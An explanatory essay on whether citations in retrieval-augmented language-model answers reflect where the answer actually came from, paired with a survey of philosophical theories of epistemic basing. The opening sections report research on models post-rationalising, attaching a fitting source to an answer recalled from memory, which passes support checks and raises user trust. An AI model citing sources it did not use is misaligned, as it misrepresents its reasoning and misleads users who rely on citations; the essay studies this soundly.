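# Testing whether a model's answer is actually based on the evidence it cites

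## What a citation claims about where an answer came from

Many question-answering systems built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) attach citations to their answers. A user asks "What is the capital of Germany?" and the system replies "Berlin [1]". The number points to one of a few passages the system fetched before answering. People who follow it expect the passage to support the answer and to be where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker "a promise about provenance". An answer can be correct and supported by the cited passage but still break that promise, if it actually came from somewhere else.

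*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a question about Germany's capital to show that a model can arrive at the same answer and citation in different ways. Suppose the model answers "Berlin" and cites passage 1, which contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model may have taken the answer from that sentence, or it may have recalled the answer from training and then cited the passage because it fitted. If passage 1 instead mentioned Berlin only as a good place to go out, a model that already had the answer might still cite it because the word "Berlin" occurs in it. The output would look the same in all three cases. Anyone who opens the nightlife passage will notice that it doesn't say Berlin is the capital. But when the passage does support the answer, users can't see whether the model used it or answered from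 memory and found a match.

### From retrieved passage to citation marker

Such systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation, a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A program called a retriever turned the question and the chunks into lists of numbers and picked the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model then received the retrieved text and the question joined together. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes an even simpler version, in which the researchers ran an off-the-shelf search tool over Wikipedia and pasted the results next to the question.

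Passages need labels so that the model can cite them. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts with an instruction, then typically five numbered passages with their titles, then the question. The model continues from the word "Answer".

Lewis and colleagues called the collection of passages "non-parametric memory". They called the other store of information "parametric memory", a term still in use. It is the information that training has left in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Engineers can open, read and replace the passages, but they have no comparably simple way to look up or edit a fact in the weights.

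A model that is given passages can still draw on its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on real user questions, and it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They also had it write quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, using a version that could weight the passages differently for each word. It relied heavily on one passage to begin the title of a novel, but after the title's first word the weights evened out, as if no particular passage mattered any more. Given only the words "The Sun" and no passages, the language model alone completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. A single phrase may therefore take its first word from a passage and the rest from memory, so an answer's source may need to be traced for quite small pieces of text.

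The way models write explains why the two sources mix so easily. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, one after another. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the step for the *i*th token of a response as

$$r_i \sim p_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{|C|},\; q_1, \ldots, q_{|Q|},\; r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Here the *c*'s are the tokens of the supplied passages (the "context"), the *q*'s are the tokens of the question, and the *r*'s are the tokens of the answer so far. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The passages enter the formula as *c*, while parametric memory enters through $p_{\text{LM}}$ itself, since the weights determine the probabilities. Both affect every token, and the procedure doesn't record how much each contributed. In the Berlin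 case, the word "Berlin" would very likely have the highest probability with or without passage 1 in the prompt.

The citation marker is one more token in this sequence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) isolated the point at which a model chooses whether to write it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, a single document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), the matching question and the opening of an answer, "The capital of Uganda is". They instructed the model never to cite information it had not taken from the document. They then measured the model's choice, after "Kampala", between an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence.

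By that point "Kampala" is itself part of the text from which the model predicts. The model can therefore add a bracketed citation because words in the document match words in the question or the answer, whether or not it took "Kampala" from the document. The experiments of van Dort and Heuss suggest something similar. The model seemed to cite largely when the same name occurred in both the document and the question, through a process that may run alongside the answering rather than depend on it. They studied one fairly small model with one document at a time, so it is unclear how widely the finding applies. It does show that telling a model to cite only what it used doesn't guarantee that it will.

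### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions. Take a statement *s* in the answer and a cited passage *a*. The citation is faithful if

- *a* was among the passages supplied to the model,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. A faithful citation must be correct, but the passage must also have helped produce the statement. For example, "Berlin [1]" is correct if passage 1 contains the sentence about the capital, but it is faithful only if that sentence also helped produce "Berlin".

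Wallat and colleagues call the failure post-rationalisation, when a model produces an answer without relying on a source and then attaches one that seems to fit. They also apply the term to the nightlife citation, as an example of post-rationalising wrongly. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) reserve it for citations that are correct but unfaithful. These are the troublesome ones because they look exactly like faithful citations on the page. The rate varies widely with the model and the test, from 1.2% of citable claims in the smallest model Abbas and colleagues tried to 57% of citations in one of Wallat and colleagues' experiments.

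The causal condition is the hard one to define precisely. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is "somewhat abstract", but they derive more concrete consequences from it. For instance, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, either the statement or the process that produced it should change. As stated, the condition also admits any kind of causal influence. Philosophers know this difficulty from the study of basing, the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person actually holds it.

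A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model garbles a fact from the passage and writes something false. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this case to explain two terms from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution finds sources that support or imply a statement, while contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to generate it. For the garbled fact, a corroborative method may return nothing, but a contributive one should return the misread passage, which someone trying to fix the error would want to see.

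Worledge and colleagues first defined contributive attribution for training data. A document contributes to an answer if the same model, trained without that document, would have behaved differently. In one of their examples, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. Under one version of their definition, a training document contributed to that answer if the model would have given the less informative answer "At least 3,000 kilometers" without it, but not if the model would have given the same length in metres. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the idea to passages in the prompt. A model that recalls "Berlin" has contributive sources in its training data and a corroborative source in passage 1. Nobody is likely to cite those training documents, which are very hard to identify after training. A citation is faithful only if the cited passage is both a contributive and a corroborative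 source.

### What a support check measures

Most evaluation of citations is corroborative. The standard tool is a support check, which typically uses an entailment classifier, a model trained to take a premise and a hypothesis and output 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 if it does not. Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, uses an 11-billion-parameter classifier called TRUE. The classifier, written as $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$, is used to compute two scores.

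Citation recall measures whether the cited passages, taken together, support the statement. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and $\phi$ returns 1 for the cited passages joined end to end; otherwise it scores 0. An answer's recall is the average of its statements' scores.

ALCE's citation precision metric penalises unnecessary citations. It counts a citation as irrelevant if the cited passage does not support the statement on its own and the statement's other citations support it without that passage. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1. Precision is the average score over all citations in the answer.

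If a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites both the passage containing that sentence and the passage on nightlife, the two passages together entail the statement, so recall is 1. The capital passage supports the statement alone and scores 1 for precision. The nightlife passage does not, and the statement is still supported without it, so that citation scores 0 and overall precision is one half. If the model cites only the nightlife passage, both scores are 0. These scores are correct, and the method's recall judgments matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time. Later work has refined the method but still tests whether the cited passages support the statement. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), some researchers have replaced the entailment classifier with a language model acting as judge, and others split answers into smaller claims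 and score each separately.

If the answer cites only the passage about the capital, recall and precision are both 1, whether the model used the passage or answered from memory and picked the passage afterwards. This is because $\phi$ takes only the text of the passage and the text of the statement as inputs, and these are identical in both cases. A stronger classifier or a careful human judge given the same two texts could not tell the cases apart either. Worledge and colleagues point out that the set of sources that corroborate an output does not depend on which model wrote it. In van Dort and Heuss's terms, a researcher can use checks of this kind to answer "Could this source support the claim?" but not "Did this source cause the claim?"

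If a model chooses its citation by looking for a passage that fits a finished answer, it is selecting for roughly the same property that the support check measures, so agreement comes "by construction", as Abbas and colleagues argue. In an extreme case from ALCE, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions with no passages in the prompt, then used a retriever to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall on one set of factual questions was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model had five passages in the prompt. The score was lower partly because the remembered answers, though often right, were worded unlike anything in the collection, so a poor score may be some evidence of where an answer came from. But the citations behind that 26.7% all passed the support check, even though none of the cited passages had been in the prompt when the model wrote its answers.

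Wallat and colleagues treat any system that adds citations in a separate step after the answer as unfaithful by design, even if its model saw retrieved passages before answering. A model that writes citations as it generates the answer may be faithful, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What the reader gains by checking

Suppose a reader opens passage 1, finds the sentence about Berlin and judges the passage trustworthy. The claim is then well supported, however the model produced it, and that is enough for a reader who only wants to know the capital of Germany. Where the answer came from matters when the reader also wants to treat the match between the claim and the passage as evidence that the system's answer was reliable.

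How much a match is worth depends on how easily it could have failed to appear. In terms of probability, finding that the cited passage agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{passage agrees} \mid \text{answer true})}{P(\text{passage agrees} \mid \text{answer false})}$$

Choosing a passage because it agrees with the answer raises the denominator of this fraction, since a false answer will also come with an agreeing passage whenever the search returned one. For example, a search for a drug's dose might return four passages that follow a revised guideline and one that predates it. A model trained before the revision gives the old dose from memory and cites the old passage. A reader who checks the citation finds the dose confirmed and has no reason to read the other four.

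Correcting the sources may not help either. Lewis and colleagues promoted retrieval partly because people can revise a collection of passages without retraining the model. But those revisions can change an answer only if the answer depends on the passages.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT questions and rate their trust in the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the links were taken at random from other participants' questions, though random links earned less trust than relevant ones. The relevant links came from a Google search that the researchers ran on each finished answer, so none of those pages had played any part in producing the text that cited them. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, even though hovering over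 a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, similarly found in about 12,000 votes on answers from search-based systems that the number of citations influenced which answer people preferred, even where the cited content did not directly support the claims.

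## Theories of what makes a belief rest on a reason

Philosophers usually introduce basing with two people who hold the same belief and have the same evidence for it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both had excellent marks and both believe they will get an A for the course. Anna believes this because of her marks, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Her belief seems better than his, even though their evidence is equally good.

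Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, explain the difference by separating two kinds of justification. Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* gives the usual definitions. A proposition is *propositionally* justified for a person who has good reasons to believe it. Her belief is *doxastically* justified if she holds it on the basis of those reasons. "I will get an A" is propositionally justified for both students, but only Anna's belief is doxastically justified.

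A belief can rest on a bad reason. In another of Bondy and Carter's examples, Sam believes that it will rain today because her weekly horoscope predicted rain and none has fallen yet. In a different version, Sam has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts and simply woke up feeling sure that it would rain. The forecast is an excellent reason, but her belief doesn't rest on it. A theory of basing has to explain why Sam's belief rests on the horoscope in the first version but not on the forecast in the second.

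### Reasons as causes

The most popular theory is that the horoscope causes Sam's belief and the forecast does not. Blake-Turner sets out the main argument for it in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*. The philosopher Donald Davidson first made this argument about actions in 1963. People often have more reasons for doing something than they act on. Someone may have three reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella suits her outfit, and it would serve as a walking stick. She may still take it only because of the outfit. The merits of the three reasons don't settle which one she acted on, since all of them favour taking the umbrella. The natural explanation is that the thought of the outfit caused her to take it and the other thoughts didn't.

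However, a reason can help cause a belief without being its basis. In *Basing Is Conjuring*, Neta imagines So-Hyun, whose friend Adede points at a hairless dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede about dogs, but the remark makes her notice the animal and remember what the breed looks like. Adede's remark is a good reason to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested, and it partly explains why So-Hyun believes this, but she bases her belief on her own memory. Causal theorists therefore say that a reason must cause the belief in the right way, and they call the wrong ways deviant causal chains. Kevin McCain, John Turri and Ru Ye have each tried to say what the right way is.

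The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives a causal definition that Paul Moser published in 1989. On Moser's account, a person's belief that P rests on a reason Q if her believing Q and her associating P with Q causally sustain her belief that P in a nondeviant manner. To sustain a belief is to keep it in place. To associate P with Q, she must at some time have been aware that Q supports P, though she need not have put this into words. That awareness must also have left her disposed to turn to Q when she thinks about her evidence for P.

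Korcz argues in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (1997) that the association requirement is too strict. Someone who reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots relies on the textbook being reliable, but may realise only later that she was relying on this. Korcz also imagines a bar that plays its customers subliminal messages about hot pretzels. Customers who respond reliably to the messages might plausibly know that the bar sells pretzels, even though they are unaware of their reason for believing it.

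Moser's definition also requires the reason to sustain the belief now. Other causal theorists require only that the reason started the belief. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have forgotten the lesson or book that taught them this, so that source no longer sustains the belief. If the belief is still justified, and justification requires a basis, the forgotten source seems the obvious candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that these people may instead have a present reason, which is that they feel sure about tigers and such feelings have proved reliable before.

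Looking only at how a belief started also causes trouble. Barry could look over his marks next week and go on expecting an A because of them, even after he had given up hoping. His belief would then rest on evidence that had no part in starting it. Blake-Turner's solution is to count both the causes that start a belief and the causes that sustain it. The basis of a belief may therefore change after someone forms it.

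### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a case in which, he thought, a belief rests on a reason that neither started it nor sustains it. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in tarot cards, so when they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does. But the murders were so gruesome that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. Only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome this desire. If he lost that faith, he would go back to thinking his client guilty, despite the argument.

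Lehrer held that the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If knowledge requires a good basis, the lawyer's belief must rest on the argument, since the cards are not a good basis. But the argument doesn't cause the belief, so a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it.

Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, took the case as an attack on any causal requirement and rejected that attack. He wrote that the more clearly he imagines the cards alone fixing the lawyer's belief, the more wrong it seems to call that belief justified (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). Robert Audi added in 1983 that the lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt, and would have believed him innocent even if he were not. Korcz replies that these objections are about the cards' unreliability, and that the story works just as well if the cards are reliable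 and the lawyer knows it. But reliable cards could justify the belief by themselves, so the fact that the belief is justified would no longer show that it rests on the argument. Korcz has to rely instead on the lawyer's sincere recognition that the argument is a good one.

Bondy and Carter think this recognition is enough. In their simpler version, brain scientists have prevented any evidence about a client's guilt or innocence from affecting a lawyer's belief. She reasons carefully from good evidence, sees that it supports her belief in the client's innocence, and would let it affect her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter say that she has made an ordinary inference, and that a belief rests on the premises a person infers it from. They concede that Lehrer's lawyer may not *know* his client is innocent, because he could easily have drawn a different card. But they think his belief can still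 be justified, and they challenge causal theorists to explain why it should matter that the evidence has no causal effect when the inference is normal.

Neta argues that a reason for which someone believes something is always also a reason *why* she believes it. The lawyer's argument shows why he ought to think his client innocent but does not explain why he does think so, which suggests that his belief does not rest on that argument. People who agree with Neta will side with Goldman, while those who think that a basis is whatever a person rests the claim on in her considered judgement will side with Lehrer. The case is too strange to settle the matter, since it is hard to imagine someone fully grasping a proof and remaining entirely unmoved by it.

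### Causes that would have operated

Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping a link between basing and causing. On the theory he developed from 1979, a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it but, in a special sense, would have. Swain called such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the definition, an event *c* (here, having the reason) is a pseudo-overdeterminant of an event *e* (having the belief) if

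1. *c* and *e* both occur, but *c* is not a cause of *e*;
2. *e* has some set of actual causes, *D*; and
3. if nothing in *D* had occurred, but *c* and *e* had occurred anyway, a causal chain would have led from *c* to *e*, with *c* causally prior to *e*.

Swain held that a belief rests on a reason if the reason either causes the belief or pseudo-overdetermines it, meaning that it would have caused the belief if the actual cause had been absent. He also counted the early steps in a long chain of reasoning as part of the basis.

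In the lawyer's case, *c* is the argument, *e* is his belief that the client is innocent, and *D* contains his belief about the cards. Suppose he had never held the belief about the cards, but still had the argument and still believed the client was innocent. He couldn't then have had the desire to think the client guilty, because it would have prevented him from believing in the client's innocence. But that desire was the only thing stopping the argument from convincing him. Without it, the argument would have caused his belief in the client's innocence, so on Swain's theory that belief actually rests on the argument.

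This differs from asking what would have happened without the cards. Without them, the lawyer would have thought his client guilty. Korcz adds that a person who lacked the actual cause of her belief might have gone somewhere else that day, been hit by a bus and never formed the belief. Swain avoids such complications by holding the belief fixed and asking where it would have come from without its actual cause, changing as little else as possible about what the person believes and has reason to believe.

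Tolliver (1982), in *Basing Beliefs on Reasons*, argued that Swain's analysis is flawed, and his best-known counterexample concerns a pendulum. A pendulum's length *L* and its period *P*, the time it takes to swing, are related (for small swings) by

$$P = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Either quantity can be calculated from the other. A physics student measures a pendulum, finds that it is one metre long and calculates a period of about two seconds. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. Now apply Swain's definition in the wrong direction. Take away the measurement but leave her both beliefs. Tolliver claims that her belief about the period would then have caused her belief about the length. If so, Swain's theory makes her belief about the length rest on a figure that she calculated from it. The requirement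 that *c* be causally prior doesn't help, because it applies to the imagined situation, in which the belief about the period would have come first.

A defender of Swain could reply that the student would need to make a new inference, from period to length, and that this is too large a change to allow. This restriction wouldn't affect the lawyer example, since he has already worked through his argument. But Korcz has another counterexample that avoids the restriction, in which the cards persuade a lawyer that her client's character is the only reason he is innocent. She therefore dismisses the good argument, which depends on his having been unable to get the murder weapon. Her belief plainly doesn't rest on an argument that she rejects. But without the cards she wouldn't have doubted the argument, and it would have convinced her. Korcz concludes that any reason for which someone believes something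 would have caused the belief in at least *some* circumstances, but he sees no way to specify those circumstances that gives the right answers.

### Judging the reason to be good

Doxastic theories hold that a belief rests on a reason if the person judges the reason to be a good one for holding it, whether or not the reason caused the belief. Philosophers call this judgement a meta-belief because it is a belief about a belief and its support. *What the Tortoise Should Do*, by Titus and Carter, discusses a passage in which Adam Leite, who defends this approach, argues that considerations could hardly be my reasons if I didn't even regard them as reasons. This supports the claim that basing requires a meta-belief, but whether a meta-belief is enough is a separate question.

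Tolliver's own theory adds a condition to deal with the pendulum. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a person bases her belief that *b* on a reason *r* if she believes both, believes that the truth of *r* is evidence for the truth of *b*, and meets the added condition. The condition is that if she were now to come to believe *r* for the first time, she would become more confident that the likelihood of *b* is at least *h*, where *h* is her present estimate of that likelihood. Learning the pendulum's length would make the student more confident about its period. According to Tolliver, arriving at the period would not make her more confident about the length, because she needs the length to calculate the period. The test therefore depends on how she would have come to believe *r*. If she could have timed the swings with a stopwatch, the period would have been new evidence about the length.

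The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which a meta-belief, the belief that one belief is a good reason for others, does not make those others rest on it. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him, including that believing in God gives him a good reason for all his other beliefs. It would be odd to conclude that Ezekiel's belief about what he had for breakfast now rests on his belief in God. Tolliver's test may not exclude this case, since someone who thinks that God's existence is evidence for all his other beliefs might well become surer of them on coming to believe in God.

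Blake-Turner gives a more ordinary example against Kieran Setiya's view that basing a belief on evidence is just holding the belief and believing that the evidence supports it. Chun believes they took a long drive yesterday because they remember filling up the car and then making the drive. Today Chun sees that the fuel gauge reads half full and recognises this as evidence of the drive. On Setiya's view, Chun's belief must now rest partly on the gauge reading. But Chun could recognise this evidence and still believe in the drive only because of the memory. If so, judging sensibly and correctly that a reason supports a belief is not enough to make the belief rest on that reason.

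Meta-beliefs may not be necessary either. Small children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence, although Bondy and Carter reply that a child who can ask and answer "why" has enough of the concept. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Korcz describes Wiley, who has spent so long looking at pictures of roadrunners that his head is full of them. In the desert he sees a small blur cross the road and concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that such blurs there usually are. Asked how he knows, he sincerely says that he saw the bird clearly. His belief rests on the blur and his background knowledge, but he would mention neither. This case is also a problem for another type of theory, listed in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), which identifies people's reasons by what they would say in defence of their beliefs.

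Requiring a belief about the reason, or meta-belief, also threatens a regress, which Titus and Carter trace to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. If having a reason isn't enough to make it the basis of a belief, it is unclear why adding a belief about that reason should be enough. Leite answers that the meta-belief is a background condition and not another premise. Titus and Carter respond that he must still say what the background condition does. If it merely helps to cause the belief, the theory has the same problem as causal theories in distinguishing right from wrong ways of causing a belief. If the person must also regard the meta-belief as supporting her inference, she seems to need another meta-belief, and so on.

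### Korcz's combined theory

Korcz thinks that both approaches are partly right. On the theory he published in 2000, which the Stanford Encyclopedia gives in simplified form, a belief rests on a reason that the person still possesses if either of two sets of conditions holds:

- The reason causes, helps to cause or sustains the belief through a chain consisting only of the person's beliefs, other reasons (including perceptions and sensations) and inferences, and she has not rejected the reason.
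- The person believes, or is aware, that the reason is a good one for the belief. The reason and the belief both help to cause that judgement in the way just described, and she has no contrary judgement.

The clause about rejection allows a basis to change while the person keeps all her old beliefs. Suppose someone believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because she believes that he was a revolutionary and that every great poet is one. She later sees that the conclusion doesn't follow, but she learns that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature and comes to believe that all winners of that prize are great poets. She still believes that Neruda was a revolutionary, but that is no longer her reason for thinking he was a great poet.

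The second set of conditions is meant to separate the lawyer, whose judgement establishes a basis, from Ezekiel, whose judgement does not. The lawyer judges his argument to be good because he has thought about the argument and its conclusion. Ezekiel's beliefs about God and breakfast played no part in producing his judgement, which came from Exidor.

Critics object that the theory is ad hoc because it joins two unlike conditions with an "or" where one would expect a single relation. Korcz replies that basing a belief on a reason means taking proper account of the reason, and that people can do this either by letting it influence them or by reflecting on its merits. The reply is principled, but it will persuade only those who already think that reflection can count when it makes no difference to what a person believes. Someone who agrees with Goldman about the lawyer has little need for the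 second set of conditions.

### Two reasons, each sufficient

People often have two good reasons for the same belief. Suppose a woman believes her neighbours are away, both because they told her they were going and because their car is gone. Either reason would have convinced her by itself, and both caused her belief. This is genuine overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is sufficient for the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares it to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg could hold it up. If neither reason caused the woman's belief in a deviant way, it rests on both.

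A simple test of whether a belief rests on a reason is to remove the reason and see whether the belief goes too. Bondy describes a dispositional theory based on much the same idea. It holds that a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. The test gives the wrong result in the neighbours example, where the woman's belief rests on both the conversation and the missing car. If she forgets the conversation, she keeps the belief because the car is missing. If she sees the car with a friend and learns that it was only on loan, she keeps the belief because she remembers the conversation. Removing one reason at a time therefore makes it look as if her belief rests on neither.

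Removing both reasons together shows that at least one of them mattered, but not which, because one may have been only a backup. Korcz explains this with an example about a lamp, taken from a discussion of Jonathan Kvanvig's objections to Swain. A timer turns the lamp on at seven o'clock, but someone in the room would have switched it on by hand if the timer had failed. The light therefore doesn't depend on the timer, even though only the timer causes it to come on. Similarly, the conversation might have convinced the woman before she thought about the car, even though she would have drawn the same conclusion from the car if nobody had told her anything.

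| What she lacks | Both reasons cause the belief | The conversation causes it, with the car in reserve | The conversation causes it, and the car would never have convinced her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Belief stays | Belief stays | Belief goes |
| The missing car | Belief stays | Belief stays | Belief stays |
| Both | Belief goes | Belief goes | Belief goes |

The results are the same whether both reasons cause the belief or one is in reserve, so no combination of removals can distinguish the two cases. This may not matter much for Swain, since a reason in reserve can be a pseudo-overdeterminant and therefore part of the basis. It matters a great deal on an ordinary causal theory, because the belief rests on both reasons in the first case and only on the conversation in the second. A causal theorist therefore has to find out how the belief actually came about.

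## Deviant causal chains and attempts to rule them out

A reason can cause a belief in a way that has nothing to do with its being a reason. The standard example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from a 1993 footnote by Alvin Plantinga. A man, whom Turri's *Believing For a Reason* calls Al, suddenly sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. Rattled, he drops his cup of tea, which scalds his leg, and he forms the belief that his leg hurts. Al's belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but the belief about his leg is based on the pain, not on having seen Sylvia.

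A deviant causal chain can begin with a good reason or a bad one. Seeing Sylvia is no evidence of a sore leg, but that alone doesn't explain Al's case, because people can base beliefs on bad reasons, as Sam did with her horoscope. In *Believing for Reasons*, Jewell (2015) imagines someone who hears thunder, becomes nervous, trips, and happens to look up and see lightning. Thunder is very good evidence of lightning, and his belief that there was thunder caused his belief that there was lightning, but he believes there was lightning because he saw it.

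A case that Ye calls Late and Birds, taken from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, works in the same way. A man believes he will be late for class, so he runs along a slippery pavement, falls on his back and sees birds in the tree above him. His belief that he is late causes his belief about the birds, but only through a freak accident. Ye therefore adds a case without the accident, Late and Running. Joe always runs when he believes he is late, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. His belief that he is late reliably causes his belief that he is running, but it isn't his reason for that belief. A reliable causal connection between two beliefs is therefore not enough for basing.

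The problem first became well known in the theory of action. *Freedom to Act* (Davidson, 1973) describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire and his belief about how to satisfy it caused the movement of his hand and would make sense of it, but he never chose to let go and didn't do it intentionally.

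Davidson thought the climber's case harder to deal with than cases in which things go wrong outside the agent. In one of those, a gunman's bullet misses the man he wants to kill but frightens some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. One might exclude this case by requiring events to roughly follow the gunman's plan. That requirement doesn't help with the climber, because his chain goes wrong before he has done anything. Adding that his belief and desire made him *want* to loosen his grip doesn't help either, because one can then ask how they produced that want and how the want moved his hand. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, but philosophers working on belief have mostly been more hopeful.

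### Keeping the chain inside the mind

Al's case seems to go wrong at the teacup, since dropping a cup is not a step in anyone's thinking. The causal part of Korcz's combined theory excludes such steps by requiring every link in the chain to be a belief, an inference or another reason, such as a sensation. Korcz calls these, taken together, the person's cognitive structure. Al's chain leaves that structure when he drops the cup and returns to it when he feels the pain. The step from the pain to the belief that his leg hurts stays within it, so the belief is based on the pain alone. The requirement also excludes Late and Birds, because of the fall, and Late and Running, because of the running.

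It is hard to say what counts as inside. When someone infers one thing from another, neurons fire between the first belief and the second, and a firing neuron is neither a belief nor an inference. Ye concludes that the condition would exclude ordinary inferences. Korcz could answer that the firing is what an inference physically consists of, not a further link in the chain.

But if brain events don't count as separate links, the condition fails to exclude faults in the brain. Turri's example is Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him, through a random neural malfunction, to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The whole chain is inside Wilt's head, and no other mental state comes between the two beliefs. Emotions also pose a problem. Jewell describes a man whose belief that there is a large, terrifying insect in his office makes him so anxious that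 he develops the delusion that someone is following him. On Korcz's condition, whether the delusion is based on the belief about the insect seems to depend, oddly, on whether anxiety counts as a sensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Korcz himself doesn't consider his condition fully satisfactory, because it is so hard to specify which events are internal in the appropriate way.

### McCain's direct causes

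McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, looks instead at how many steps separate the reason from the belief. He uses James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, *X* causes *Y* if, in at least some circumstances, an ideal experimenter could change *Y*, or its probability, in a regular way by intervening on *X*. An intervention sets the value of *X*, suspends the usual causes of *X*, and affects *Y* only through *X*.

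McCain needs two more specific notions, which he illustrates with a fire. Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but a short circuit in the wiring produces a spark, which starts a fire.

*X* is a *direct cause* of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while the experimenter holds every other variable under consideration fixed at some value. The short circuit is not a direct cause of the fire, because it works only through the spark. If the experimenter fixes whether there is a spark, changing the wiring makes no difference to the fire. The device is a direct cause, because when there is oxygen but no spark, whether there is a fire depends on whether the device works.

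*X* is an *actual cause* of *Y* if changing *X* would change *Y* while the experimenter holds fixed the direct causes of *Y* that aren't on the path from *X*. The experimenter may fix them at any values that would have left *Y* as it was if *X* had kept its actual value. The experimenter can therefore switch off a second sufficient cause before testing the first, which removes the difficulty with overdetermined beliefs. By this definition, the short circuit is an actual cause of the fire, but the device, which failed, is not.

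On McCain's account, a person's belief rests on a set of good reasons *R* at a given time if and only if

1. each reason in *R* is a direct cause of the belief,
2. each reason in *R* is an actual cause of the belief, and
3. the person would still have the belief if an experimenter kept every reason in *R* as it is and set all the belief's other direct causes to zero, meaning that they were absent.

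McCain uses the first two conditions to define basing in general. He adds the third for cases where the question is whether a person's reasons justify a belief. It requires those reasons to be jointly sufficient for the belief. If Sally has some evidence that she will be promoted but would not believe it without wishful thinking, her belief fails the third condition.

In Al's case, let *S* be his belief that he sees Sylvia, *P* the pain and *B* his belief that his leg hurts, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. *S* is a direct cause of *B* only if there is some value *p* of the pain for which

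$$B(S=1,\,P=p) \neq B(S=0,\,P=p)$$

There is no such value, because Al believes his leg hurts if it does and doesn't believe so if it doesn't, whether or not he thinks he has seen Sylvia. His belief about Sylvia is therefore an actual cause of *B* but not a direct one. The pain meets all three conditions.

This result depends on including the pain in the list of variables, since *S* would otherwise count as a direct cause. McCain says that the list should include anything that might plausibly influence the belief, mostly mental states. He thinks it doesn't matter how the brain gets from one mental state to the next, so odd neural events along the way don't stop a belief from being based on a reason. That is plausible when the reasons are good, but harder to accept for Jewell's Margo, whose brain lesion makes her belief that her coffee is bitter directly cause and sustain a belief that the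 actor Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. Margo's case meets both of McCain's conditions for basing in general, and Jewell takes him to be committed to calling it basing.

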